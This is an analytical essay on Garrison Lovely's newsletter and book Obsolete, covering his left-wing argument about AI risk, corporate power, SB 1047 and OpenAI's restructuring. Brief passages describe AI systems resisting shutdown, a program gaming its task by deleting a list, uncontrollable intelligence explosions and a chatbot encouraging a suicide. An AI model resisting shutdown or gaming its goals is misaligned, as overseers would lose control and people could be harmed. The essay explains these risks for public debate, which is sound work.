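# Obsolete: Garrison Lovely's newsletter and its left-wing case for AI safety

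## Who Garrison Lovely is and what Obsolete set out to do

Obsolete is a Substack newsletter about the political economy of artificial intelligence, meaning how ownership, profit and state power shape what the industry builds and who benefits. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist in Brooklyn, writes it. The newsletter began around the start of 2024, took its present name later that year, and has shared that name with Lovely's first book since September 2026. Lovely, who is openly left-wing, argues that the left should take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously, and that people who already do should look much harder at corporate power.

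That puts him between groups that mostly don't get along. *AI safety* is the research and advocacy community mainly worried about catastrophic or existential harm from advanced AI, where "existential" covers human extinction and any permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. *AI ethics* is the community mainly worried about harm AI does now, such as bias, surveillance and unaccountable decisions. People in AI ethics often argue that talk of extinction overhypes the products and distracts from that harm. On his podcast, *The Most Interesting People I Know*, Lovely (2024) reported that complaint and granted that many people in AI safety don't pay much attention to present harms. He also cited a 2023 survey of machine learning researchers, the largest on the subject, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe. In an early Obsolete post,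 *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, he described a third camp, the boosters, who agree that very powerful AI is possible and mainly fear that regulators will stifle it.

This powerful AI is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a more commercial definition, which Lovely quoted in Obsolete's *End of an Era*: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." A goal defined in terms of economically valuable work would understandably interest a writer on the left.

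Lovely spent years in effective altruism (EA) before writing about AI. EA is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good, and it has funded much AI safety work.

### From McKinsey to a podcast

Lovely once worked at McKinsey, the management consultancy, and later wrote about it for *Current Affairs*, a left-wing magazine that also ran his writing on psychedelic drugs. In 2023 *The Nation* put his "Confessions of a McKinsey Whistleblower" on its cover, and by Lovely's own account it was the magazine's fourth most popular story that year. He has also written about prisons, philosophy, alternatives to the police (a standard left-wing subject), and fish welfare (a typical concern of effective altruists).

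Lovely's interview podcast, *The Most Interesting People I Know*, which he started in 2019, has the same mixture. The first episode, released on 23 May, featured Chloe Cockburn, who led grant-making against mass incarceration at Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to EA. Two weeks later he re-released the episode with an opening endorsement of Tiffany Cabán, a public defender running for Queens District Attorney without corporate PAC money. Soon afterwards he interviewed Nathan J. Robinson, the editor of *Current Affairs*, and they discussed, among other things, why EA and the left overlap so little.

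Lovely announced the show on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, describing it as science, ethics and "(mostly) politics" and promising more guests from EA. Replying to a comment there, he admitted that he tends to treat an exchange of ideas as an argument to win, which he put down partly to his personality and partly to years of competitive debate.

The podcast stopped in May 2021, after an episode on Bill Gates and vaccine patents, and returned in October 2022 with a clearer purpose. Lovely told the forum that he focused on EA and left-wing guests and had been "pretty involved in both communities" for five years. He thought EA was missing out on good people because nobody had presented its arguments to them in the right way. He offered his new episode as an "onboarding ramp" for leftists who might be open to EA, though he did not expect all leftists to be persuaded.

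That episode, released on 26 October 2022, was a conversation of more than two and a half hours with Habiba Islam, a leftist careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, an organisation that grew out of EA. They discussed whether one can be both an effective altruist and a leftist. In the notes to The Most Interesting People I Know, Lovely wrote "I think you can", though he saw real tensions. He had once had "grand plans" for reconciling the two, in which EA would teach the left to set priorities and respond to evidence, while the left would teach EA to build movements, analyse power and learn from history. He wrote that time had tempered these plans, and that he now thought there were good reasons for the two to stay distinct.

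His timing was poor, because the crypto exchange FTX collapsed within weeks and ruined the reputation of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, one of EA's largest donors. Lovely added a note that Islam no longer stood by her description of Bankman-Fried as an example of someone doing good. Still, Obsolete looks a lot like a smaller version of the old plan. It is confined to AI safety, a worry that EA people took up early, and it applies a left-wing analysis of power.

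### Turning to AI

Lovely explained his move to AI in *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, an interview with Robinson from the second half of 2024. AI had interested him since college, partly for the questions it raises about consciousness and partly for the political question of what values a system should have if it can change the world. After ChatGPT came out, many people wanted to write about it. Lovely held off because he has no technical background and assumed that others would do it better. But he told Robinson that much of what they wrote either rehashed company press releases or dismissed the technology out of hand, and he thought he could improve on that.

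His second reason was that even people who doubt that machines will ever rival human intelligence have to deal with the fact that powerful people believe they will and act on that belief. He cited the tens of billions of dollars that the United States was putting into chip manufacturing and the export controls meant to keep certain semiconductors from China.

The first big result was "Can Humanity Survive AI?", a 9,000-word cover story for the socialist magazine *Jacobin* in January 2024. Lovely spent five months on it and talked or corresponded with three dozen people.

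### The launch and the name

The newsletter probably began around the same time, in the winter of 2023–24. In August 2023, Lovely released an episode on nuclear weapons on his podcast, *The Most Interesting People I Know*. In the next episode, a 9 May 2024 interview with the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, he mentioned that he had started a Substack since the previous episode. The newsletter's archive includes the post announcing the *Jacobin* story, which suggests that it was running by then.

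Lovely's newsletter may not have been called *Obsolete* at first. In May 2024 he wrote only of "a Substack". By late October he was writing of "The Obsolete Newsletter", in a story about Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, whose resignation Fortune (2024) covered on 24 October. No announcement of a name change has turned up, so the change can only be dated to between May and October 2024, and even that assumes he would have used the name in May if he had already had it. Reletter's *Obsolete*, an entry in a directory of newsletters, has an address built from the words "Garrison's Substack", which is weak evidence that the newsletter once had a plainer title.

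The book may well have had the name before the newsletter did. In April 2026, Obsolete readers learned that Lovely had spent nearly three years writing the book, so he would have started in mid-2023, before the newsletter existed under any title.

### What Lovely says it is for

On the About page, Lovely explains the name by saying that some of the most powerful and best-funded organisations in history are trying to build systems "that would make humanity obsolete." He concedes that it's "far from clear that they will succeed", but writes that the companies and the people running them deserve critical examination regardless, as part of a wider effort to understand and govern advanced AI collectively. He made the same argument with Robinson. The stakes are enormous if the companies succeed, and even if they fail, they will have spent a great deal of money and swayed a good deal of public policy.

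Lovely's other, more modest stated aim is to help readers "parse" the AI debate, which he calls "confusing, messy, and frustrating." He writes that, depending on whom you ask, AI is salvation or doom, a fad or the last invention anyone will need to make.

He does not mention the left in that statement. A new reader could take Obsolete for a neutral guide, since only the magazines in Lovely's biography suggest otherwise. The early publicity for the book, which shares the "depending on who you ask" passage with the newsletter, was more explicit about its politics. One bookseller's description of Lovely's *Obsolete* lists among the book's questions why the left has mostly ignored or dismissed existential risk from AI, and what the left can and should do about it. Readers seem to have recognized the newsletter as left-wing anyway. In *Recommended by Philosophy bear*, the blogger known as Philosophy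 bear praised it as technically informed, highly researched and "politically left-wing", with attention to both catastrophic and other risks.

Lovely has changed his one-line description of Obsolete over time. An older About page has "the intersection of capitalism, geopolitics, and artificial intelligence". Another tagline, still on Reletter in the spring of 2026, had capitalism, "great power competition" and the race to build superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human across nearly all fields. The current description is "the political economy of artificial intelligence". This covers the same subjects, since political economy includes both firms competing for profit and states competing for power. Lovely has also kept the statement of purpose beneath it almost word for word, changing "newsletter" to "publication", so the evidence that he is retreating from the word "capitalism"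 is weak.

The site combines original reporting, analysis, and notices of what Lovely has published elsewhere, with a separate section for OpenAI's long attempt to restructure itself as a for-profit company. Lovely published twelve posts from the end of October 2025 to the end of September 2026, although Reletter lists the newsletter as weekly. He published none between mid-December and 9 April because he was finishing the book.

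### The book's long road to print

The first subtitle of Lovely's book *Obsolete* was *Power, Profit, and the Race for Machine Superintelligence*. One bookseller listed the book for 2 October 2025, and a library supplier listed it for 26 November, at 200 pages. Neither date turned out to be realistic, as Lovely wrote in a post on 28 October that he was in the middle of "frantic book writing", with a deadline of 21 November.

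A new subtitle followed, and then kept shifting by a word:

| Subtitle | Release date given |
|---|---|
| *Power, Profit, and the Race for Machine Superintelligence* | October, then November 2025 |
| *The AI Industry's Trillion-Dollar Race to Replace Humanity—and How to Stop It* | 23 June 2026 |
| *… to Replace You—and How to Stop It* | May 2026 for direct orders, 23 June for everyone else |
| *… to Replace Us—and How to Stop It* | 29 September 2026 |

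Lovely announced the "Replace You" version of *Obsolete* on 9 April 2026 and promised copies in May in the headline. He later changed the month to August. OR Books, a small radical press, published the book with Nation Books on 29 September. It is 384 pages long, nearly double the length given in early listings.

The delays are ordinary for a first book on such a fast-moving subject. The change in subtitle is more interesting, because the original named a topic and every later version contains an instruction. Lovely said in April that he had wrestled most with what to do about AI, and that he had at first favoured milder proposals to avoid looking naive. By the time he finished, he wanted the industry's project stopped. Readers who had subscribed in 2024 for help understanding a messy debate were reading an advocate by 2026.

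### Who supports it

Lovely has disclosed two sources of institutional support, including a period as Reporter in Residence at the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The network's profile of him from that period, *Garrison Lovely*, gives his subject as the intersection of AI risk, economics and geopolitics. The residency has since ended, according to his OR Books biography, also titled *Garrison Lovely*.

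A grant from JueYan Zhang, through the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, pays for part of the work on Obsolete. Lovely discloses it on the About page and adds that the publication "maintains complete editorial independence." He gives no amount, date or terms, so it is unclear what share of the costs the grant covers. Reletter lists only free issues, so subscriptions probably don't cover much of the rest.

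Obsolete received a grant from an AI safety funder. Such funders presumably want the public to take catastrophic risk seriously, and Lovely was making that case to an audience that had mostly ignored or dismissed it, so it's fair to infer that the funder liked his direction. It's also fair to read him a little more warily on the safety community's conduct or reputation, since a freelancer who has had one grant may want another.

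The order of events suggests that Lovely doesn't hold his views because of the grant. He says he had been involved in EA since about 2017, and before August 2023 he had worked as a media consultant for Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker with links to EA. The older About page has the same statement of purpose but no funding disclosure. He might have had a grant then and not mentioned it, but it would be strange to hide it and later disclose it voluntarily. More likely, the funder picked a writer who already agreed with it. A left-wing journalist who thinks that extinction talk is a marketing trick would have a hard time getting this grant, so the public ends up with more of one kind of left-wing writing about AI than it otherwise would.

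Readers have only Lovely's word that he is editorially independent, but they can check whether he publishes things that people in AI safety would rather not read. There is some sign that he does. When he announced the book, he faulted the field for a "narrow focus on technical solutions" and promised to show where its core concepts fall short. That criticism is mild, though, and plenty of people in AI safety would agree with it. A suspicious reader on the left would learn more from his 2022 forum post than from the grant, because in the post Lovely was openly trying to bring leftists into effective altruism with no grant involved.

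## The argument that AI risk is a problem of corporate power

Lovely first made the argument in full in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), his cover story for *Jacobin*. He opened it with people who seem comfortable with AI replacing humanity. Google cofounder Larry Page has reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training an AI by rewarding what it does), told Lovely that consciousness "can go on without meat humans." Yoshua Bengio responded that what the two men want should be a crime.

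Lovely then turned to the three camps in the debate. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning, are the most prominent scientists in the safety camp. He interviewed Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji from the ethics camp, who research the harm discriminatory AI systems already do. His example of a booster was the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who has written that any slowdown will cost lives. Lovely thought the safety and ethics camps were wasting their anger on each other, and he spent much of the essay on why the companies behave as they do.

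### From cheap labor to extinction

Lovely's argument starts with the cost of wages. He wrote that employers already use AI to watch and control their workers, but "the real dream is to cut humans out of the loop." An obedient AGI would never tire or need a bathroom break. In Obsolete he added that it would come with "no risk of unionizing, and no wages", just the cost of the computation. He sees AGI as the latest step in managers' long effort to make people work more like machines, which he traces from Frederick Taylor, the founder of "scientific management", to Jeff Bezos of Amazon.

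Lovely imagines a future GPT-7 that can do most of what an employee does and costs a few dollars a day to run. Each copy would earn far more than it costs, so its owner would put the profit into more copies until there were billions of digital workers. Some of them could do AI research and design better successors, which could then do the same. Safety researchers call this an intelligence explosion, and it is their usual explanation of how useful AI could become AI that nobody can control. Such an AI could do harm without malice, and Lovely borrows Stephen Hawking's comparison with engineers who flood an anthill for a hydroelectric project but have nothing against ants.

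The argument connects the left's usual worry about AI to the safety community's. AGI would be a good employee because it is cheap, fast and easy to copy, and it would be dangerous for the same reasons. A company that makes it a better employee therefore also makes it more dangerous, whether it means to or not. One doesn't have to be a Marxist to see this. Ajeya Cotra, a risk researcher at Open Philanthropy, told Lovely that a maximally efficient market economy would end up without people, because "humans are just very inefficient creatures for making money."

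The labor half of the argument holds even if the extinction half is wrong. In This Is Hell!'s *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a radio interview about the essay, Lovely said that a true AGI would probably leave fewer jobs and more production, so that who gets the surplus becomes a political question. OpenAI had pledged to cap investors' returns at a hundredfold and give its nonprofit everything above that, but he pointed out that the public had to take the company's word for it. His suspicion was justified, since he reported in October 2025 that regulators had agreed to let OpenAI scrap its profit caps.

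### Why good intentions don't help much

If the people running these companies know about the danger, they could presumably build more slowly. Lovely thinks that competition stops them. After ChatGPT came out, Google declared a "code red" and rushed out a chatbot of its own, called Bard, over the opposition of staff, some of whom called it "a pathological liar". A Google researcher told him that big companies in a hurry for market share treat safety as "a kind of silly distraction." Testing takes time and money, and the company that skips it gets to market first, while much of the risk falls on people who never agreed to it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubts that intentions matter much under this kind of pressure. (Lovely notes the irony that Hendrycks also advised Elon Musk's AI company, xAI.)

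Bard is weak evidence about catastrophe, since its failures mostly just embarrassed Google. OpenAI is a better case, because its founders foresaw the problem and tried to prevent it through the company's structure. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in 2021 that they had been nervous about "the incentive for unlimited profit", and they had put a nonprofit board in charge, with a legal duty to humanity rather than to investors. In November 2023 that board fired Altman. Microsoft, which had put $13 billion into the company, offered jobs to Altman and every employee. Most of the staff threatened to accept, while a planned sale of their shares valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned within a week, and most of the directors who had voted to fire him left the board.

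Lovely acknowledges later reporting that suggested the directors fired Altman because they distrusted him, not because of an immediate safety dispute. So this wasn't a case of profit defeating a safety measure. But the board had the legal power to overrule the investors and still couldn't keep Altman out for a week, and there is little reason to think it would have done better if the dispute had been about a dangerous model.

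An obvious objection is that extinction is bad for shareholders too. The owners of a chemical plant can live away from its pollution, but they couldn't escape a rogue superintelligence. Lovely's best answer is the unilateralist's curse, an idea from the safety community. If many people can each take a risky step, the least worried person effectively decides for everyone, however sensible the rest are. Over a few decades, many people came to believe that AI could wipe out humanity, and the most ambitious and risk-tolerant of them founded the companies now in the lead. Altman himself predicted, a few months before OpenAI existed, that AI would probably end the world and that there would be "great companies" until then.

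In other words, the industry selects for people who will take the bet. That seems right, but it makes the argument less purely about capitalism. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI firm Conjecture, told Lovely that much of the motive is the fantasy of being the "doom king", and Lovely himself lists glory as a motive alongside riches. Someone who wants to live forever or be the most important person in history would be dangerous under any economic system, though private investment gives such people the money to try.

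Lovely's last step answers the objection that we could just unplug a dangerous AI. He replies that a model powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably also be the most valuable thing in existence, and that unplugging the New York Stock Exchange might be easier. Safety researchers usually worry that a capable system would itself resist a shutdown, since it can't achieve its goals while it is off. Lovely's argument applies even to a passive system, because its owners and customers would resist the shutdown. This makes the argument harder to dismiss, since it doesn't depend on AI systems becoming more autonomous. Three sceptics told him that they had seen no convincing evidence of that happening, which was reasonable to say in 2023 but is much less so now that companies sell agents that do long pieces of work on their own.

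### "Capitalism versus humanity"

Lovely concluded from these steps that the important divide is between people trying to make AI more profitable and people trying to make it more humane. He put trillion-dollar companies on one side and civil society groups, including both the safety and the ethics camps, on the other. These groups' values, he wrote, "routinely clash with profit maximization." The essay ends more bluntly, with the line "In short, it's capitalism versus humanity."

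Lovely compares corporations with the kind of AI that safety researchers fear. A misaligned AI pursues a goal its makers didn't intend, or pursues the goal they gave it in a way they would hate. He cites a program that was supposed to remove the sorting errors from a list and did so by deleting the list. A corporation also has a simple goal, profit, and can do things that none of its members could do alone. It pursues profit by making good products, but also by building monopolies and poisoning rivers. Lovely's example is ExxonMobil, which had established by 1977 that its product was warming the climate, but lied to the public about it and built its oil platforms higher.

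People on the left often dismiss AI risk by saying that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence. Lovely told Obsolete readers that he doesn't find this "exactly reassuring". Anyone who believes it already accepts that a powerful system pursuing a narrow goal can do enormous damage, and that its makers may be unable to stop it. Those two claims make up most of the AI safety community's argument.

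The comparison has limits, since a corporation works at human speed and can't copy itself overnight. Its staff can also strike, leak documents or refuse an order. These differences arguably strengthen Lovely's argument, because they would all disappear if AI replaced the staff. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, an AI policy think tank, told him that anyone worried about capitalism now should worry more about an economy run largely by AI systems that companies have trained to maximise profit.

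The evidence still doesn't fully support the slogan. Lovely showed that competition between lightly regulated firms makes AI more dangerous, but he didn't show that an economy without capitalists would have been careful. The Soviet Union's record gives little reason to think it would have been.

### The empty seat

This is why the essay criticizes the left. Socialists who wrote about AI usually focused on discrimination, or on automation in a world of weak unions. Lovely argued that by not engaging seriously with what future systems could do, they were "ceding their seat at the table." Politicians were already frightened. Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator, said he was more terrified than optimistic, and the Democrat Chris Murphy warned of disaster. Legislators will get their ideas about very powerful AI from the tech industry if nobody else talks to them about it.

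Lovely also thought that the left would respond differently to existential risk. Many early believers in that risk went into highly theoretical research or founded AI companies, but he wrote that "a different type of person" would try to get people to stop building the thing. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, questioned the boosters' claim that AI is inevitable. She told him that facial recognition had looked inevitable in 2018 and that many places have since banned it.

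Someone also has to decide what goals an obedient AGI should pursue, which Lovely compared to writing a constitution for a new country. The philosopher David Chalmers told Lovely he wasn't sure he trusted tech companies to get such questions right. This concern is probably the best reason for leftists who think extinction is science fiction to care about AI risk.

### The money

Lovely backed the argument with figures, some of which need to be read with care. By one estimate, AI safety start-ups and nonprofits received $144 million in 2022, four times the 2020 level. Lovely compared this with the roughly $94 million spent on AI lobbying in the first three months of 2023, according to OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics.

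The two figures measure different things. The $144 million is a year of funding for organisations, some of them companies, so it is surely far too high as a measure of lobbying by safety advocates. The $94 million is probably too high as a measure of AI lobbying, too. American lobbying disclosures list the issues an organisation lobbied on but give only one total for the quarter, so a sum built from them includes the same organisations' lobbying on other issues. The essay's estimate that tech firms spent €113 million lobbying the European Union in 2023 doesn't isolate AI either. These figures are therefore unsuitable for estimating how much the industry outspends its critics on AI policy.

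Investment figures support his point better. Companies put more than $600 billion into AI between 2020 and 2022, about $200 billion a year, which is over a thousand times the safety figure. Spending has grown a lot since then. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending that year, though not all of it is for AI.

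### The Obsoleting Project

Lovely's 2026 book focuses on the AI industry's attempt to build machines that replace human labor altogether, which he calls the Obsoleting Project. In the excerpt published in Obsolete, he asks readers to think of AGI as a machine that "produces labor itself" rather than as a new kind of brain. Earlier automation let owners swap some labor for capital, as when a tractor replaced the scythe, but they still needed people, who take a long time to raise and educate. A machine that makes labor would remove that limit. Lovely calls the project "an inequality engine" because it turns huge amounts of capital into other people's unemployment for the benefit of shareholders.

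The new name is useful because arguments about AGI often get stuck on whether a machine could really think, which matters little to someone who has lost a job to one. Sceptics can still doubt that the machine will be able to do the job. Christopher Webb, reviewing the book in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), admits that the accusation sounds paranoid at first but points out how candid the companies have been. But OpenAI's definition of AGI mentions only "most economically valuable work", while Lovely's name for the project implies all of it. He expects executives to reply that AI will assist workers or that people will find new jobs. He dismisses this as "bromides" a bit too quickly, since economists have long argued about how far new jobs make up for automated ones. His case depends on AGI being different because it could do the new jobs too.

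Lovely also adds a fourth camp, AI reformers, to the three in the essay, which he now calls worriers, accelerationists and critics. He describes himself as a reformer, someone who thinks the technology is impressive but that the wrong people are using it for the wrong things. Jacobin quotes him attributing both present harms and possible catastrophes to "competitive pressure, concentrated power, and a staggering lack of accountability." On this view, a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide and a future AGI that threatens everyone's security would both result from companies racing to release products with nobody able to hold them to account.

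It's a better formula than "capitalism versus humanity" because it describes conditions that a government could change. It also lets Lovely disagree both with safety researchers who think only about technical fixes and with critics who assume the technology is useless.

### Four layers of alignment

The book's main theoretical idea is the "alignment polycrisis". Alignment normally means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Lovely calls this technical alignment and adds three more problems. Normative alignment is about wanting the right things. The economic problem is the pressure on unregulated competitors to do only as much alignment as helps them compete. The geopolitical problem is the fear of foreign rivals, which he says people often invoke cynically and which drives a self-fulfilling race.

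An imaginary insurance company illustrates how the layers work. It employs 5,000 people to handle claims and buys an AI model that obeys its owner perfectly.

Nothing is wrong at the technical level. The owner tells the model to process claims, and it does so without lying, cheating or exceeding its instructions, which would delight many safety researchers.

The owner then uses the model to dismiss all 5,000 people. Whether this was a good thing to want is a normative question. Shareholders may think it was, but the staff will not. The model doesn't protect the staff, because it reliably follows the owner's instructions.

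Suppose the owner has a conscience and keeps everyone on. A rival insurer buys the same model, fires its own staff, cuts its prices and takes the customers. This competition is the economic layer, and it means one owner's decency won't save many jobs for long. It also affects which good behaviour the company pays for. The company will insist on a model that never leaks customers' data, because leaks are expensive, but it has much less reason to want one that reminds customers of claims they forgot to make.

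A legislature could solve that by binding every insurer at once. But lawmakers hear that China will pull ahead if they restrict automation, and officials in Beijing hear the same about America. Each government takes the other's refusal to act as proof that it can't risk acting either.

The 5,000 people are out of work even though every machine followed its instructions. In this sense, Lovely says in Obsolete, solving the alignment problem is not "sufficient". He says it isn't necessary either, since if nobody builds a machine that can replace everyone, nobody has to work out how to control it.

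But the layers aren't equally dangerous. If obedient machines put insurance workers out of work, voters could still choose to tax the insurers, whereas no vote could reverse humanity's permanent loss of control. Whether the other layers belong in the same crisis depends on how much power ordinary people would keep once nobody needed their labor. They couldn't strike, and governments would depend on a few companies for most of their revenue. Economic misalignment could be about as permanent as technical misalignment if democracy can't survive those conditions. If democracy can survive them, Lovely has grouped a very serious but familiar political problem with extinction.

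### From slowing down to stopping

In the 2024 essay, Lovely proposed no programme of his own. He wrote that there were far too many policy ideas to discuss properly, reported the safety community's call to "slow down", and devoted most of his policy discussion to arguing that China was no excuse for inaction. He cited a *Foreign Affairs* article reporting that Chinese language models were at least two to three years behind and relied heavily on research published abroad, so an American slowdown would slow China too. The gap is now a matter of months, which makes this part of the essay less reassuring.

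Lovely considered milder proposals for the book, including telling governments to "build a pause button". He dropped them after laying out everything that could go wrong with machines able to replace human labor fully, because only stopping seemed to avoid all of it. He told readers of Obsolete that in trying to impress "Very Serious People" he hadn't been serious himself. In July 2026, he welcomed the AI industry's biggest open letter yet as a step that didn't go far enough, under the headline "We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence".

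The polycrisis helps explain Lovely's reasoning. Better technical research, a fairer tax system and a treaty with China would each help with a different problem, but any of them could succeed while the others failed. Not building the machine would avoid all four problems. Lovely also doesn't want to wait and see whether progress stops by itself. Lovely (2026) introduced a passage cut from the book, in *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall*, by conceding that nobody knows whether AI will keep improving. He added that nobody knows when it will stop either, and that pretending otherwise is increasingly dangerous.

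Lovely admits that he first had to persuade himself that the project could be stopped. The enormous sums going into it are the best reason to think both that it might succeed and that nobody can stop it. Growing public alarm about AI and his research on the Nuclear Freeze movement of the 1980s changed his mind.

Even so, stopping would avoid the technical problem only if rival companies and governments all kept to it, and the economic and geopolitical layers are mostly reasons they wouldn't. Lovely answers that the people in charge won't act "unless enough of us demand it of them." Public pressure could work in the United States, but it's harder to see how it would work on the government in Beijing.

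## How the newsletter applies the argument in its reporting

A California bill had already tested Lovely's faith in public pressure in 2024. SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required safety measures from developers of the largest AI models and made them liable for some harms. Most of the AI industry fought the bill, even though three polls found strong support for it across the state. By mid-August it had met almost no opposition in the legislature, but the state Assembly had not yet voted on it.

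### SB 1047

Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, a story for *The Nation*, described executives who say they want regulation until someone tries to regulate them. Sam Altman had once described the worst case for AI as "lights out for all of us", yet companies and their trade groups now said it was too soon to act. Almost immediately afterward, Lovely published *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* in Obsolete, covering two new developments.

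Eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, asking him to veto the bill if it passed. Lovely called their letter "industry talking points repackaged under congressional letterhead". The top signatory was Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. She had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from big tech companies and venture capital, and her daughter worked on Google's legal team. But Lofgren's district covers much of Silicon Valley, so she had reason to side with its employers even without their money, which makes these ties weaker evidence of industry influence.

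Lovely's argument about federal law was better supported. Lobbyists kept saying that Congress, not the states, should deal with AI. Wiener told him that telecoms companies had said the same about his own net neutrality bill, while making sure Congress did nothing. Lovely concluded that it's worth checking who is blocking a federal law when a lobbyist asks for one.

Wiener's side also amended the bill, dropping a proposed new regulator and replacing a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the weaker "reasonable care". Much of this was for Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, whose position was "support if amended". Anthropic didn't want the state to punish companies for breaking safety rules before any harm had happened. It preferred that each developer write its own safety plan and be held liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. It mostly got its way, since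 the state attorney general could now seek civil penalties only after a catastrophe or when one was imminent. Lovely thought this weakened the bill less than it seemed to, because nervous lawyers would make most companies comply regardless. He also passed on a safety researcher's list of Anthropic's rejected requests, which included weakening whistleblower protection and making auditors optional.

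Why would companies that warn of catastrophe fight a bill to prevent one? Lovely gave three explanations:

1. The bill applied from $500 million of damage or a mass-casualty event, a much lower bar than extinction.
2. It relied on liability. A licensing system might help big companies by keeping out small ones, but no company wants more exposure to lawsuits.
3. The people running the companies really do think that their products could be very dangerous.

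The third explanation makes more sense when combined with the second, because a company that half expects its product to cause a disaster has more to fear from liability than one that thinks its product is harmless. But Astral Codex Ten, a widely read rationalist blog, recorded that Anthropic eventually supported the bill, as did Elon Musk's xAI, while OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it. Anthropic talks about catastrophe at least as much as its rivals do, so Lovely's explanations account for the industry's general hostility but not for which companies supported the bill. He was also wrong to expect that no major company besides Anthropic would support it.

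Lovely was right about how the bill would end. He had expected the industry to concentrate on Newsom, because no California legislature had overridden a veto since 1979, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), Lovely blamed an industry pressure campaign. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that the companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". That has changed a little since January 2026, when California's SB 53 began requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar requirements from January 2027. Both laws rely mainly on disclosure, which companies mind much less than liability.

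### OpenAI

Miles Brundage left OpenAI less than a month after the veto, and the company disbanded his AGI readiness team. Obsolete led with Brundage's opinion that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world isn't ready either. Brundage added that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree.

Brundage's farewell to OpenAI was mostly friendly, so Lovely read it closely for signs of trouble. Brundage had written that the limits on what he could publish "have become too much", and that he had already told executives and the board a good deal about what the company needed to do. Lovely quoted an observer who took this to mean that they hadn't listened. Lovely also noted that Brundage, who had been attracted to OpenAI partly by its nonprofit status, was leaving amid reports that the company wanted to restructure as a for-profit.

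Lovely allowed that Brundage might have had few complaints. He also suggested that a worried insider might stay polite to avoid discouraging other safety-minded people from joining. This theory is plausible, but it makes the letter nearly useless as evidence, since an angry letter and a friendly one would both be read as signs of trouble.

In an appendix, Lovely looked up four papers that Brundage had co-written in 2019 and 2020. Of the 29 authors who had been at OpenAI when the papers came out, five were still there. He warned that he might have counted some people twice and that five years is "an eternity in startup world". He didn't make a similar count for OpenAI's other papers, which would have shown whether people in safety and policy left faster than everyone else. He had better evidence in a *Fortune* report that more than half of the employees focused on AGI safety had left within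 a few months, during a year in which OpenAI's total staff more than doubled.

The restructuring then became Obsolete's biggest subject. Lovely's *Reporting on OpenAI's restructuring* lists seven posts on it from February to October 2025. OpenAI wanted to end its nonprofit's control over its business and turn the business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could each have blocked the plan.

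In April, Lovely obtained a 25-page letter urging regulators to preserve OpenAI's nonprofit structure, which he covered in Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*. The more than 30 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for giving up control of a company that might build AGI. Lovely disclosed that he had once consulted for a grantmaker that one of the letter's main authors had just left, and that another author's organisation shared a funder with him.

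OpenAI announced on 5 May that the nonprofit would stay in control. Many people called this a victory, but Lovely was doubtful the same day, in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, because Altman also wanted "a normal capital structure". That implied an end to the caps on investors' profits. Altman argued that the caps had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but made less sense with many competitors. Lovely answered that the caps only matter if OpenAI becomes extremely profitable. If investors thought that was impossible, they would have had little reason to push for removing the caps.

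Less than two weeks later he had another leak, a 13-page letter from OpenAI's lawyers to California's attorney general. In *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, Lovely (2025) used it to explain how the nonprofit could keep control in name but lose most of it in practice. The existing agreement put the company's mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Under the new plan, the nonprofit could fire directors, but directors in office would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. Legal scholars could find no case in which a court had held a Delaware public benefit corporation liable for neglecting its mission.

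Lovely read too much into one detail. The lawyers had written that "many potential investors" declined to invest because of OpenAI's structure, and he said this directly contradicted a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's October funding round was oversubscribed. Both can be true, since a round can be oversubscribed even if many investors decline. OpenAI didn't reply to his request for comment.

The two attorneys general allowed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. In Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, Lovely reported their conditions and published the new company's charter, which he had obtained. Directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, and a safety committee can stop the release of a model. He pointed out that the nonprofit and the company had the same directors, apart from the committee's chair, so the nonprofit's power to fire them might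 do little to constrain them.

In place of the profit caps, the nonprofit got 26% of the company, then worth about $130 billion, with more to come if OpenAI's value grew more than tenfold over 15 years. Lovely used an economist's estimates to work out what this could cost the public. If AGI made OpenAI worth $30.9 trillion, the old caps would have left Microsoft with less than 1% and sent the vast majority to the nonprofit. If OpenAI merely does well, the nonprofit is probably better off with the shares, because under the caps it would have received little until investors had made their enormous returns.

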